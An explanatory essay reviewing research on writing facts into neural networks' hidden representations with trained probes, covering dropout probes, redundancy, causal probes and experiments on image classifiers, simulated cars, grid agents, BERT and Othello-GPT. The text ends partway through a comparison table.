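Probes take little compute to train compared with most networks. In their 2022 language experiments, Tucker and colleagues trained one in about two minutes on an Nvidia RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card. Finding the best layer takes more compute, because it requires training a probe for every candidate layer and trying out edits with each.

At test time, M₋ and M₊ each run once, just as they would without an edit. The loop between them runs only the probe, so its running time depends mainly on the probe's size and the number of steps. In the 2021 study, a single edit took up to a minute on the older RTX 2080, but edits averaged less than a second each when Tucker and colleagues processed 80 at once. Much of that time was probably unnecessary, because each edit continued until 5,000 steps had passed without improvement, and in brief trials, waiting for only 50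 gave similar results. The later language study reported about one second per edit. Laguna and colleagues processed 512 images at a time and describe their edits as taking seconds.

These times are fine for an experiment or a doctor reading an X-ray, but too long for a passenger in traffic, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in a second. Processing many edits together doesn't help, because the passenger is waiting for one. A linear probe largely removes the problem. For a layer of 128 numbers, like those in the simulated cars, the formula for the smallest edit requires a few hundred multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in far less than a thousandth of a second.

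## Why can an edit convince the probe and leave the network unmoved?

Even a fast edit may do nothing to the driving command if the later layers use z differently from the probe.

### The angle between the probe and the network

Suppose the later layers also rely on a weighted sum of z, with weights u. Adding t·w to z changes that sum by t(u·w). If u and w are perpendicular, u·w is zero and the sum stays the same, however large t is.

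In the worked example, w was (2, 1) and the edit took z from (0.2, −0.4) to (1.2, 0.1). The effect on the later layers depends on u:

| Later layers' weights, u | Weighted sum before the edit | Weighted sum after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, −2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, −3) | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the edit makes the later layers respond as if a car had become less likely.

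The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.1, an edit along w must be ten times as long as an edit along u to have the same effect on the later layers. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.09 for 128 dimensions and 0.02 for 2,304. So unless something aligns w with u, they will be close to perpendicular.

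A smooth network responds to a small enough edit as if it took one weighted sum, even though real layers do more than that. In this case, u is the gradient of the network's output with respect to z. This gradient can differ from one image to the next.

The final layer is a simpler case because it often just multiplies z by a table of weights. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk point out in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) that any part of z that these weights multiply to zero does not affect the layer's output, though a probe can still use it. One of their image classifiers turned 192 numbers into 100 scores, so an edit could move z in at least 92 independent directions without changing any score.

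### Why accurate probes point in different directions

A probe's weights depend on what it has to ignore as well as what it detects, so a probe and a network that both detect cars can end up with different weights. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses a model in which the network writes a property along one direction, s, while unrelated "distractors" vary along others. The ideal weights for reading the property are perpendicular to the distractors, so they generally don't point along s.

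For example, suppose a nearby car adds (1, 0) to z, and glare adds some multiple of (1, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) detects the car perfectly because the glare cancels out. The smallest edit that raises this probe's score by 1 is (0.5, −0.5). If the later layers add the two numbers in z, a real car changes their sum by 1, but the edit doesn't change it.

A possible remedy is to keep the probe for reading and write along s. A developer can estimate s by subtracting the average representation without a car from the average with one. Doumanoglou and colleagues also estimate it from a probe's scores, dividing the covariance between each number in z and the score by the variance of the score. If cars and glare occur independently, both methods give (1, 0) in the example.

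Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, draw a similar distinction from a different theory. They treat the representation of a sentence as a sum of pairs, each binding a word to a role such as subject or object. Reading the subject requires weights that cancel the other roles, while changing it requires adding the difference between the new word and the old one, bound to the subject role. In three language models, edits built this way had almost the same effects as swapping in the representation of a sentence with the new subject, with correlations above 0.999.

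High accuracy also doesn't determine a probe's weights. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used two methods to find directions in Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, that distinguish real things from invented ones, such as a country called Norlandia. Both directions separated real from invented almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found something similar in a harder task, sorting a model's wrong answers to medical questions into three types. Two methods were right 51.2% and 51.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but the cosines between their directions were only 0.23 to 0.54.

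### Redundant encoding

A probe has even more ways to read a property if the network stores it more than once. Tucker and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that represents a picture as 32 numbers, two of which each record whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. The probe may learn to use one of them while the later layers use the other.

In the simplest version, z = (c, c), the probe's weights are (0, 1) and the later layers' weights are (1, 0). The probe is accurate and the network uses the property, but the edit changes only the second number, so the output stays the same. A researcher who tried this edit could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the property.

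Redundancy can also make an edit fail even when the network uses the edited copy. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) compares this to two people who each throw a rock at a bottle, either of which would break it. Stopping one of them doesn't save the bottle. Similarly, if a network brakes a car whenever either copy indicates another car nearby, writing "no car" into one copy will not release the brakes.

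### How dropout probes spread the edit

To solve this, Tucker and colleagues train the probe with part of its input missing. Their dropout probe has an extra first layer that sets each number in z to zero with a fixed probability, called the dropout rate. The zeroed numbers change with every batch of training examples. A probe that relies on a single copy of the information fails whenever that copy is zeroed, so it does better by using all the copies. The software turns dropout off when it makes an edit.

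For a linear probe, it is possible to calculate what masking does. Suppose the dropout rate is q and the software multiplies the surviving numbers by 1/(1 − q), as is standard, to keep the average score the same. If the probe's loss is the squared difference between its score and the correct value, the average loss over all possible masks is

(s − w·z − b)² + (q/(1 − q)) Σ wᵢ²zᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss without masking. The second is a penalty on the squared weights, each scaled by the square of the number that weight multiplies. For the usual classification loss, a similar result holds only approximately.

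With two identical copies, the score depends only on the sum of the two weights, so (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. An even split makes it as small as possible.

Splitting the probe's weight between the two copies changes the edit. With weights (0, 1), raising the probe's score by 1 requires an edit of (0, 1), which has no effect on later layers with weights (1, 0). With weights (0.5, 0.5), it requires an edit of (1, 1). This edit changes both copies, so the later layers' sum rises by 1 whichever copy they use.

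A linear probe that starts with weights near zero would divide its weight almost evenly between exact copies, even without masking, because gradient descent gives their weights identical updates. But an ordinary probe relies much more heavily on a copy that has larger values or less noise. Masking reduces this imbalance, although a very noisy copy will still get little weight. Dropout may not prevent the glare problem, in which the probe's weights differ from the direction of writing for a good reason.

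### How much redundancy do networks have?

Tucker and colleagues measured redundancy using mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They split the representation Z into halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and calculated

R = I(S, Z₁) + I(S, Z₂) − I(S, Z)

where I(S, Z) is the mutual information between the property and the representation. If each half held different information about the property, the two amounts would add up to the total and R would be zero. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

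In the grid game, the property was which of the eight cells around the parent contained obstacles, and Z was the parent's hidden state of 128 numbers. Each half of Z carried about 0.7 nats of information about the property, and all of Z carried about 0.8, so the redundancy R was 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6. Redundancy was also positive for the child and the simulated cars.

Tucker and colleagues made the same comparison for BERT, a Google language model, in their 2022 study. The property was each word's depth in the tree that describes the sentence's grammar, and Z was the word's 768-number representation at the fourth layer.

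| Network | First half | Second half | Whole | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent in the grid game | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| BERT trained to fill in missing words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| BERT trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

These figures are estimates, because nobody can calculate mutual information directly for so many numbers. They come from MINE, a method that trains a separate neural network to maximize a lower bound on the true value. The agent paper says the result "proves" redundancy, which is too strong, because R subtracts the estimate for the whole representation. If that estimate is too low, R is too high. For the parent, there would be no redundancy if the whole representation carried 1.4 nats instead of 0.8.

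This explanation is less plausible for the BERT result. For the question-answering model to have no redundancy, the whole representation would have to carry 5.5 nats of information about a word's depth, which requires at least 245 different depths. Ordinary sentences have far fewer. The estimates for the halves could still be too high, because a neural estimator can memorise its training examples, but they would have to be far too high for there to be no redundancy.

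A positive R means only that the probe and the network could use different copies, not that they do. Splitting the representation at its midpoint is also arbitrary, and a network that spreads a property thinly over all the representation's numbers would have a positive R too.

### The reversal on question answering

The strongest evidence that this problem affects real networks comes from two studies of BERT that reached opposite conclusions. In the first, from 2021, Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's representations of ambiguous sentences, such as "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", followed by a question about who had the telescope. They edited the representation towards the structure in which the girl has it, then separately towards the one in which the boy does. If the model used syntax, the two edits should have pushed its answer in opposite directions.

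Edits made with probes for the distance between words in the syntax tree worked as intended on a BERT trained to fill in missing words, but not on one trained to answer questions. On the second model, the researchers tried four kinds of probe on all 25 layers. The probes read syntax accurately, but the answers depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which syntactic structure they wrote into it. They concluded that the model might not use the syntax the probes detected, but said they couldn't prove this.

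The 2022 study found that a question-answering BERT used syntax. One set of 256 prompts included "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Edits to the second layer shifted the model's predictions by at most 2% when made with ordinary probes, and by roughly 20% when made with probes that had a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller for the two kinds of ambiguity from the 2021 study, but every positive dropout rate still produced larger effects than no dropout.

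The second study also used a smaller version of BERT and trained its probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. Longer training mattered, because the small effect of ordinary distance probes shrank when the researchers went back to 30 passes. The best evidence for dropout's effect is therefore the 2022 study's comparison between probes that differed only in dropout rate. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at reading syntax, so the larger effects can't be due to greater accuracy. They also can't simply be due to larger disturbances of the representation, because the researchers measured the difference between edits towards two opposite structures.

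Edits made with dropout probes still moved the predictions of two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another by no more than 1%. This held at every dropout rate, even though the redundancy estimate for one of the models was high. The models may not use syntax. They also answered that the second sentence followed on every prompt, and if they were nearly certain of that answer, even a real change in the later layers might barely have affected the probabilities.

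So if an edit fails, a developer can't conclude that the network ignores the property without trying other probes. The same study then used dropout probes to improve the question-answering model's answers, which nobody had reason to try while people accepted the 2021 result.

### What non-linear probes add

A linear probe can't detect some properties. Suppose a car is nearby whenever two numbers in z have the same sign. No weighted sum can separate (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but a probe with a hidden layer can. An edit computed with that probe can also depend on the current z, raising the second number if the first is positive and lowering it if the first is negative.

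Trained networks sometimes store information in forms that linear probes miss. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The networks did this perfectly, so they must have stored which number was in which position, but linear probes could not fully recover that information from some of them.

In the 2021 BERT study, multi-layer probes read syntax better than linear ones and produced larger changes in the missing-word model. This contradicted the common advice to keep probes simple. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had made their syntax probes linear so that the probes couldn't compute the structure of a sentence themselves.

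That advice reflects a worry that a powerful probe may compute the property itself. If a representation still contains most of the image, a large enough probe could learn to detect cars from it. The probe would be accurate even if the driving network did not detect nearby cars, and edits that follow its gradient would fool the probe but might not affect the network. Tucker and colleagues therefore judge a probe by how its edits change the network's output. If an accurate probe's edits have no effect, the probe may be computing the property itself.

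But a change in the output doesn't show that an edit worked, either. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested non-linear probes on small tasks where the researchers knew which variables should affect the answer. The edits changed both what the probes read and how the network answered, but the network almost never gave the answer that the new value implied. Editing a variable that should have had no effect disrupted the answers just as much. The paper concludes that these edits worked more like adversarial examples than like new information.

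Which probe works best is therefore an empirical question. Extra layers help if the property is stored in a non-linear form, but they also give the probe more ways to find irrelevant patterns. In Tucker and colleagues' image classifier, a two-layer probe was more useful than a linear or three-layer one. A developer can test a probe by using it to write in a known value and checking whether the network's behaviour shows the expected change.

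### Finding the directions the network uses

Galeone and colleagues recently measured this mismatch in the language model Gemma 2-2B. They compared a direction that detected invented entities with one that made the model refuse to answer, and found a cosine of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A second detector, built from the difference between average representations, was no better aligned with the refusal direction, and adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

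This is strong evidence that a good detector can be a bad tool for control, but the angle is less informative. The refusal direction came from the final layer's weights for words such as "cannot", so the comparison leaves out any earlier layers that convert "this entity is invented" into "refuse". Another model, Llama 3.2-1B, had a similar angle but refused every question about an invented entity. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be controlled.

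*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) also reports small cosines between the direction that represents a concept and the direction that makes a model write its name. In two models, the typical value was 0.01 or 0.02 for mathematical concepts, while for emotions it averaged 0.06 and 0.09. Earlier work had steered language models successfully with emotion directions, so even such a small cosine may be enough to steer a model if the edit is strong.

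Liu's medical study is a clearer failure. Liu used a language model's representations to detect when the model had gone wrong in a long chain of reasoning on a question it usually answered correctly. None of 29 ways of adding a direction to the representation produced a reliable improvement on 1,273 questions. However, the detector was only modestly accurate, and "this reasoning is going wrong" doesn't contain the right answer. Writing in "there is a car on the left" gives a network much more specific information to use.

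The most detailed account of why such edits fail is Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. For a small step v, they break down the change in the probability of words associated with a concept, which corresponds to u·v, into three factors:

u·v = capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much an edit changes the model's output scores. Responsiveness is how easily the probability of the relevant words can change in the current context, and it is low when that probability is already close to zero or one. Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the scores and the words that ought to become more likely. In tests on four language models and 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of an edit by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less likely.

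The models' sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Ordinary linear probes put much of their weight in other directions. Shafran and Geva therefore trained "causal probes", whose weights were limited to the 128 directions to which the later layers were most sensitive on average. Typical accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Dropout probes also sacrifice some accuracy for influence, but they spread their weight widely, regardless of which directions the network uses.

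The causal probes' fixed directions are still a compromise, because the best direction for promoting the same concept varied greatly between contexts. Software could calculate u afresh for each input, but someone would have to specify which output should become more likely. In a car, the passenger would have to choose between braking and steering, and so would be giving a command again. A causal probe avoids this because its training labels describe the property, and the later layers only limit where the probe can detect it. Shafran and Geva tested whether their probes could make a model write about a concept, which is easier than correcting one fact about one input.

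## How much did it help in the original experiments?

Tucker and colleagues tested correcting single facts in three settings: an image classifier, simulated cars at a junction, and a pair of agents that have to meet on a grid. In each setting, they wrote a fact they knew to be true into a frozen network. They ran each experiment with five newly trained networks or teams, and tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A rate of 0 gives the ordinary probes used in earlier work.

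| Task | Fact written in | Success without edits | Success with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in an image | Animal or vehicle | About 51% | 53% with a linear probe, 54% with dropout |
| Cross a junction when one car can't see others | Whether another car is at the junction | 86% | Median above 99% for dropout rates up to 0.8 |
| Find a child that has the wrong location | The child's true location | 0% | Nearly 80% |
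| Find the child when the parent can't see obstacles | Obstacles around the parent | Roughly 50% | Higher, but shown only in a plot |
| Find the child with both faults | Both facts | 0% | 72% |

The sizes of these gains are not comparable because the researchers deliberately broke the agents in the lower four rows, while the image classifier simply wasn't very good.

### Telling an image classifier "animal" or "vehicle"

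The classifier came from *Training a Classifier*, a beginners' tutorial for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It sorts the tiny colour pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into six classes of animal (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four of vehicle (airplane, automobile, ship and truck). Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The tutorial trains the network for only two passes through the data. The run shown on its page reached 54% accuracy, ranging from 36% for deer to 82% for ships, and the versions that Tucker and colleagues trained averaged about 51%.

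The probes learned to tell animals from vehicles using the output of the third layer in a six-layer network. Edits with ordinary linear probes raised accuracy to about 53%. More gradient steps helped, and accuracy reached 54% with 600 steps and dropout.

On the 1,000 test images, a gain of two points is about 20 more correct answers. Chance typically shifts accuracy on 1,000 images by about 1.6 points, although comparing the same classifier on the same images before and after an edit is more precise. The gain is probably real, because it appeared with every type of probe and grew with the number of steps. The extra point from dropout is less certain. The official test set has 10,000 images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so a larger test would have been easy.

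Tucker and colleagues write that two-layer probes "dramatically outperformed" linear ones, but they show the size of the difference only in a plot whose scale is marked up to 56%. Three-layer probes helped less than two-layer ones. The researchers suggest that non-linear probes make better edits, as in their earlier work on language models, but that adding layers eventually stops helping.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the probe's shape from the effect of the edit's strength. The same number of steps can move z' further with one probe than with another, because their gradients differ in size. Results with linear probes were also still improving at 600 steps, the most the paper reports, so longer edits might have closed part of the gap.

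### How much could the hint have helped?

Knowing that a picture shows an animal reveals an error only if the classifier has called it a vehicle. It doesn't help if the classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, because both are animals.

Better classifiers make surprisingly few of the errors that the hint exposes, which are confusions between animals and vehicles. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for mathematicians, tabulates all the mistakes of one network that classified 80.1% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Only about one in six of those mistakes confused an animal with a vehicle. *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive* (2023) similarly found, across several network designs, that most errors confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another.

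If one in six of the 51% classifier's errors also confused animals with vehicles, those errors would account for about 8 of its 49 points of error. The true figure is probably higher, since a weak network makes more mistakes that look random. So the linear probes' gain of two or three points was well short of what perfect use of the hint could have achieved.

Tucker and colleagues did not include a much simpler way to use the hint in their comparison. When someone says "animal", the software can delete the four vehicle classes from the classifier's output and choose the highest remaining score. Unlike an edit to the third layer, this is guaranteed never to turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the right class stays on the list and still has the highest score. If deleting classes fixed half of those 8 points, accuracy would rise to about 55%, slightly more than the linear probes achieved.

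In fact, deleting classes is the best possible use of the hint if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. An image's class already determines whether it shows an animal, so by the rules of probability

P(class | image, animal) = P(class | image)/P(animal | image)

for the six animal classes, and zero for the four vehicles. Suppose the classifier gives 40% to truck, 30% to cat, 20% to dog and 10% to ship. After the hint, cat has 30/50 = 60% and dog has 40%. An edited representation could beat this only by making up for errors in the classifier's probabilities.

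The same approach can be used when the person is sometimes wrong. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) combined people's answers with a standard classifier's output to identify 200 bird species, allowing for mistakes by both. In the example above, suppose the person is right 90% of the time. Multiplying the animal probabilities by 0.9 and the vehicle probabilities by 0.1, then rescaling them to add up to one, gives cat 54%, dog 36%, truck 8% and ship 2%. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) points out that the method assumes people's error rates don't depend on what the image looks like. A blurry image could easily break this assumption by misleading both the person and the classifier.

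The image experiment is evidence that an edit can make a frozen network more accurate, but nobody needs such an edit for this task, because a person who can see that a picture shows an animal can usually name the animal too. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) notes that people easily distinguish almost all the images that its network got wrong.

Tucker and colleagues also suggest that companies could use such edits to improve an AI system without retraining it from scratch. For this classifier, retraining would help far more. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) uses a recipe designed to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its training runs took about four seconds on one graphics card. A classifier with that accuracy gets only 6% of images wrong. If the hint could correct one in six of those errors, using it perfectly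 would add only one percentage point.

### Helping a car that can't see its neighbours

The driving experiment is closer to the passenger's problem. Its simulated junction comes from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018). There, cars can't see each other and have to communicate to avoid crashing. Tucker and colleagues made the task easier by giving a small network each car's location and the contents of the eight surrounding grid cells. For each car, the network outputs either go or stop. Up to five cars shared the grid during training, and after 3,000 episodes they collided less than 1% of the time.

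The researchers then deleted all nearby cars from one car's observations and ran it with one normal car. They counted a collision if both entered the junction at the same moment. Even without help, 86% of runs had no collision, presumably because the cars often arrived at different times or the normal car stopped.

The probes predicted whether another car was next to the junction, using the output of the network's second layer. When the software wrote in the true value, the median share of collision-free runs rose above 99% for every dropout rate from 0 to 0.8. The edits prevented more than nine in ten of the collisions and restored the performance of an undamaged car. Dropout made no difference in this range because the probes already worked without it. At a rate of 0.9, the median was only 94%. Tucker and colleagues attribute this to the probe failing to learn the right pattern when so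 much of its input is missing.

All these results come from three-layer probes. The researchers found no substantial difference between two-layer and three-layer probes. They report no driving results for linear probes, so it is unclear whether the much faster formula for linear probes would also prevent collisions.

The larger problem is that the researchers counted only collisions. An edit that made the car stop more often for any reason would reduce collisions, and a car that never moved would have none. If the researchers had also measured how long the cars took to cross, they could have checked whether the edited car stopped only when it needed to.

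Another useful control would be an edit of the same size that carries no information. *Human Interventions as Labels* compares its probes with others trained on shuffled labels, and editing with a shuffled-label probe would be the equivalent test for writing. If the cars still avoided each other, the improvement could not be due to the information written in. Tucker and colleagues report no such control. The edits probably did convey the information, since the cars had learned to respond to their neighbours, but the collision counts alone don't establish this.

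Even if they did, the driving experiment can't show much about the advantage of informing a network over commanding it, because when a car can only go or stop, "there is another car at the junction" is close to an order to stop. Tucker and colleagues describe the experiment as a simple case in which the information was clearly related to the expected behaviour.

### Finding a lost child

The grid game avoids this problem, because neither fact determines what the parent should do. The parent and child start at random places on a 5×5 grid, where each cell has a 10% chance of containing an obstacle. The parent has 20 steps to reach the child. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the parent ends there, and nothing otherwise. A parent that hits an obstacle can't move for the rest of the episode. The researchers trained five teams until they succeeded every time.

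The agents communicate through IC3Net, the network that Singh and colleagues developed. One agent's message to another is its own hidden state, a list of 128 numbers. With two agents, the parent's memory network receives

e(o_parent) + C h_child

at each step, as well as its own memory from the step before. Here e(o_parent) is the parent's observation after some processing, h_child is the child's hidden state, and C is a table of weights that also comes from training. Training favours whatever messages help the team earn its reward, and the result is a code that only these two networks share.

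Whether such a code carries useful information depends on the reward. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the prey earned a reward for every step it avoided capture, and it learned not to send messages to its pursuers. The child in the newer game shares the parent's reward, so training pushes it to send its location.

Tucker and colleagues simulated a lost child by placing the parent in the lower left corner and the child in the upper right, but setting the child's observed location to the upper left. Without edits, the parent never found the child. They then used probes to write the true location into the child's hidden state and cell state. Because the hidden state is also the message the child sends, this changed the message, and the parent reached the child's actual corner in nearly 80% of runs.

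This is the paper's best evidence that an edit can convey a specific fact. In the driving experiment, almost any disturbance that made the car stop would have looked like success. Here the parent, which nobody had edited, had to end in one particular cell out of 25. The edited network had to express the corrected location in a code that no person understood, and the parent had to use that code to find its way around obstacles. A random disturbance is very unlikely to produce that result in four runs out of five.

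But the researchers used the same corners in every run. The child can be in any of 25 cells, and for each there are 24 wrong locations it could observe, so the experiment tested one of 600 possible corrections. That one could be unusually easy, for example if the network stores rows and columns separately and only the column needed to change. Testing random pairs of locations would have shown whether it was, with little extra work.

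The effect of dropout was also odd. When the researchers edited only one or two of the 20 steps, low dropout rates seemed to do worse than no dropout, while rates above 0.5 did better. With a rate of 0.9, editing only the first two steps gave a success rate of nearly 80%. If dropout works by making the probe use every copy of the information, even a little should help, or at least do no harm. Tucker and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

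### Guiding a blindfolded parent

The other fault removed all obstacles from the parent's observations. About half the runs then ended in a collision, as expected. The shortest route between the two corners takes eight moves and passes through seven cells before reaching the child. Each cell is clear with probability 0.9, so the chance that all seven are clear is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

In this experiment, the software wrote the true contents of the eight surrounding cells into the parent's memory but left the parent to choose its own route. The parent collided less often with these edits. More gradient steps gave better results at every dropout rate, and probes with dropout rates between 0.5 and 0.8 often did better than ordinary probes.

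With both faults at once, the success rate rose from zero to 72% when the probes had a dropout rate of 0.7. Correcting only the child would probably have given about 40%, because the parent would have learned where to go in about 80% of runs and then hit an obstacle in half of those. So both edits must have contributed, and they did not seriously interfere with each other. Tucker and colleagues say this "hints at a sort of compositionality", meaning that people could combine separate corrections. Two facts in two different agents are a fairly easy case, though, because edits have more opportunity to interfere with each other when they write several facts into the same representation.

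### Conditions that favoured the edits

No people took part in any of these experiments. A program supplied the facts, which were always true, complete and on time. In the grid game, it reported all eight cells around the parent after every move, which would be demanding for a person. The researchers measured the performance of agents helped by this program, although the paper's abstract refers to improving "human-agent team performance".

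Some of the same researchers did work with human partners in a separate study, *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022). They trained agents to send messages that people could learn to understand. Participants learned the agents' code faster and better when it was built around prototypes, which gave the messages meaningful structure, than when each message was an arbitrary symbol. Editing with a probe would spare people from learning a code at all, but the 2022 experiments did not test whether people would find it easier.

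The faults were also unusually simple. Deleting a neighbour from a car's observations left what looked like an ordinary empty road. The network had seen many such roads in training, so its hidden representation was normal except for one missing fact. Glare or a dirty lens could distort many properties at once and produce a representation unlike any the network had computed before, in which case correcting one property might not be enough.

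The networks' observations during training included the neighbouring cars, the obstacles and the child's location, and the networks had to use this information to do well. A developer can't assume the same of a network that drives from camera images.

The researchers could have repaired all the broken agents without probes by putting the missing values back into the observations. That isn't possible with a camera image, so the method can still be useful, but the results with correct observations provide a standard for judging the edits. With correct observations, the cars avoided collisions more than 99% of the time and the grid teams always succeeded. The edits fully repaired the car by that standard, but the lost child still wasn't found in about a fifth of runs, and the doubly broken team failed in more than a quarter.

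Even these figures are somewhat optimistic for the grid game, because they are the best results from many combinations of dropout rate and number of steps, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how well the same setting will do next time. No single dropout rate suited every task, since 0.9 worked well for the lost child but poorly for the car. Rates between 0.5 and 0.8 are a reasonable place to start, but a developer would need to choose among them on one set of trial runs and measure success on another.

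## Has it worked in language models and game-playing networks?

Researchers have edited language models and game-playing networks for two purposes. Sometimes they write in a true fact to correct something the network has got wrong. More often they write in something false, such as a chess position that differs from the real one, and check whether the output changes to match. These false edits can't correct a mistake, but they test whether the network uses a property, and they are much easier to study because researchers don't have to wait for the network to fail.

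### Correcting singular and plural

In a 2018 experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues supplied a language model with true facts. An English verb has to agree with its subject even when other nouns come between them, and language models often get the verb wrong when one of those nouns differs in number from the subject. The researchers took an existing LSTM and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It did so for 78.1% of ordinary sentences but only 70.7% of nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replaced the originals so that meaning couldn't help.

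Probes showed that many of the mistakes began before the model had reached any misleading noun. Averaged over the words of the sentence, a probe on the second layer's cell state read the subject's number correctly 91% of the time when the model chose the right verb and 65% when it chose the wrong one. Guessing would have given 50%. The gap was already present at the subject. An edit should help with this kind of failure, because the network normally stores and uses the property but has stored it badly for this sentence.

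After one small edit at the subject, accuracy rose to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences and 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The first gain comes from only three sentences: the model got 35 of the 41 ordinary sentences right instead of 32. The second gain is better evidence because there are nine nonsense versions of each sentence, and the model got 279 of these 369 right instead of 261. The edit removed a third of the errors on ordinary sentences and a sixth of those on nonsense sentences.

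The edit also had little effect on most of the model's other predictions. In a sentence that began "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unedited model gave "suggest" a slightly higher score than the correct singular, "suggests". The edit made "suggest" much less likely and hardly changed the scores of the words before it.

Most of the errors remained, though. The researchers had tried other step sizes, so a stronger edit at the same place probably would not have helped much, but a second edit later in the sentence might have. In the sentences that the model got wrong, probes did worse than chance just after the misleading noun, so the model may have lost or overwritten some of the corrected values there.

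### Supplying the structure of a sentence

Tucker and colleagues wrote the grammatical structure of a whole sentence into the question-answering BERT, after dropout probes had shown that the model used syntax. This is much richer information than whether a noun is singular or plural.

One of the test's 288 prompts was "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", with a question asking what was green. The answer is the cabinet because "was" is singular; with "were", it would be the keys. Writing the correct structure into the representation at the fourth layer improved the model's answers. Dropout probes usually improved them more than ordinary probes did.

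The paper shows the size of the improvement only in a plot, but a table gives exact figures for a smaller set of prompts, which the researchers used to choose the layer. With edits at the fourth layer, the best rate of exactly correct answers was 62.5% for ordinary probes and 65.6% for dropout probes. Nearly all the scores in the table are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 prompts and the difference was two answers. The table has no score for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much the edits helped overall.

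This test is a weak example of a person helping a network, for the same reason that telling an image classifier "animal" is. Anyone who can supply the structure already has the answer, because the structure specifies which noun "which was green" describes. The method would make more sense if a separate grammar program supplied the structure and the language model used it for a harder task.

The same edits didn't help two versions of BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tucker and colleagues tested these models on 486 prompts from HANS, which is designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. One prompt pairs "The doctor near the actor danced" with "The actor danced". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, even though the first ends with those words. One model always answered that the second sentence followed, so it was right on half the prompts. Writing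 the correct structure into its representations made no significant difference. The other model had trained on HANS examples and was right 99% of the time, so it had little room to improve.

Half of the first model's answers were wrong, and they stayed the same after the researchers supplied the fact it needed. The model probably matches words and doesn't use sentence structure for this task, so correcting the structure doesn't change its answers. The same kind of edit helped the question-answering model because that model does use structure and sometimes gets it wrong.

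The probes may also have missed the copy of the structure that the inference model uses, although dropout makes this less likely.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Board games allow a stricter test because the rules determine exactly how the output should change. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Changing the colour of a single disc can therefore make some moves legal and others illegal.

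Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Probes with one extra layer could read whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, so the network had computed the position from the moves.

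The researchers then changed one disc in the network's hidden representation of the board in each of 1,000 partial games, but left the list of moves as it was. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. The unedited network made 2.68 errors on average, and the edited network made 0.12. Each illegal prediction takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

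Another 1,000 tests used boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach. The network did slightly better on these, averaging 0.06 errors. It had never trained on such positions, so it can't have been repeating moves from similar games. It must have been applying something close to the rules to the board the researchers had written in.

Nanda and colleagues matched these results in 2023 by adding a single vector at each edited layer. The table compares the main tests.

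| Edit to Othello-GPT | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
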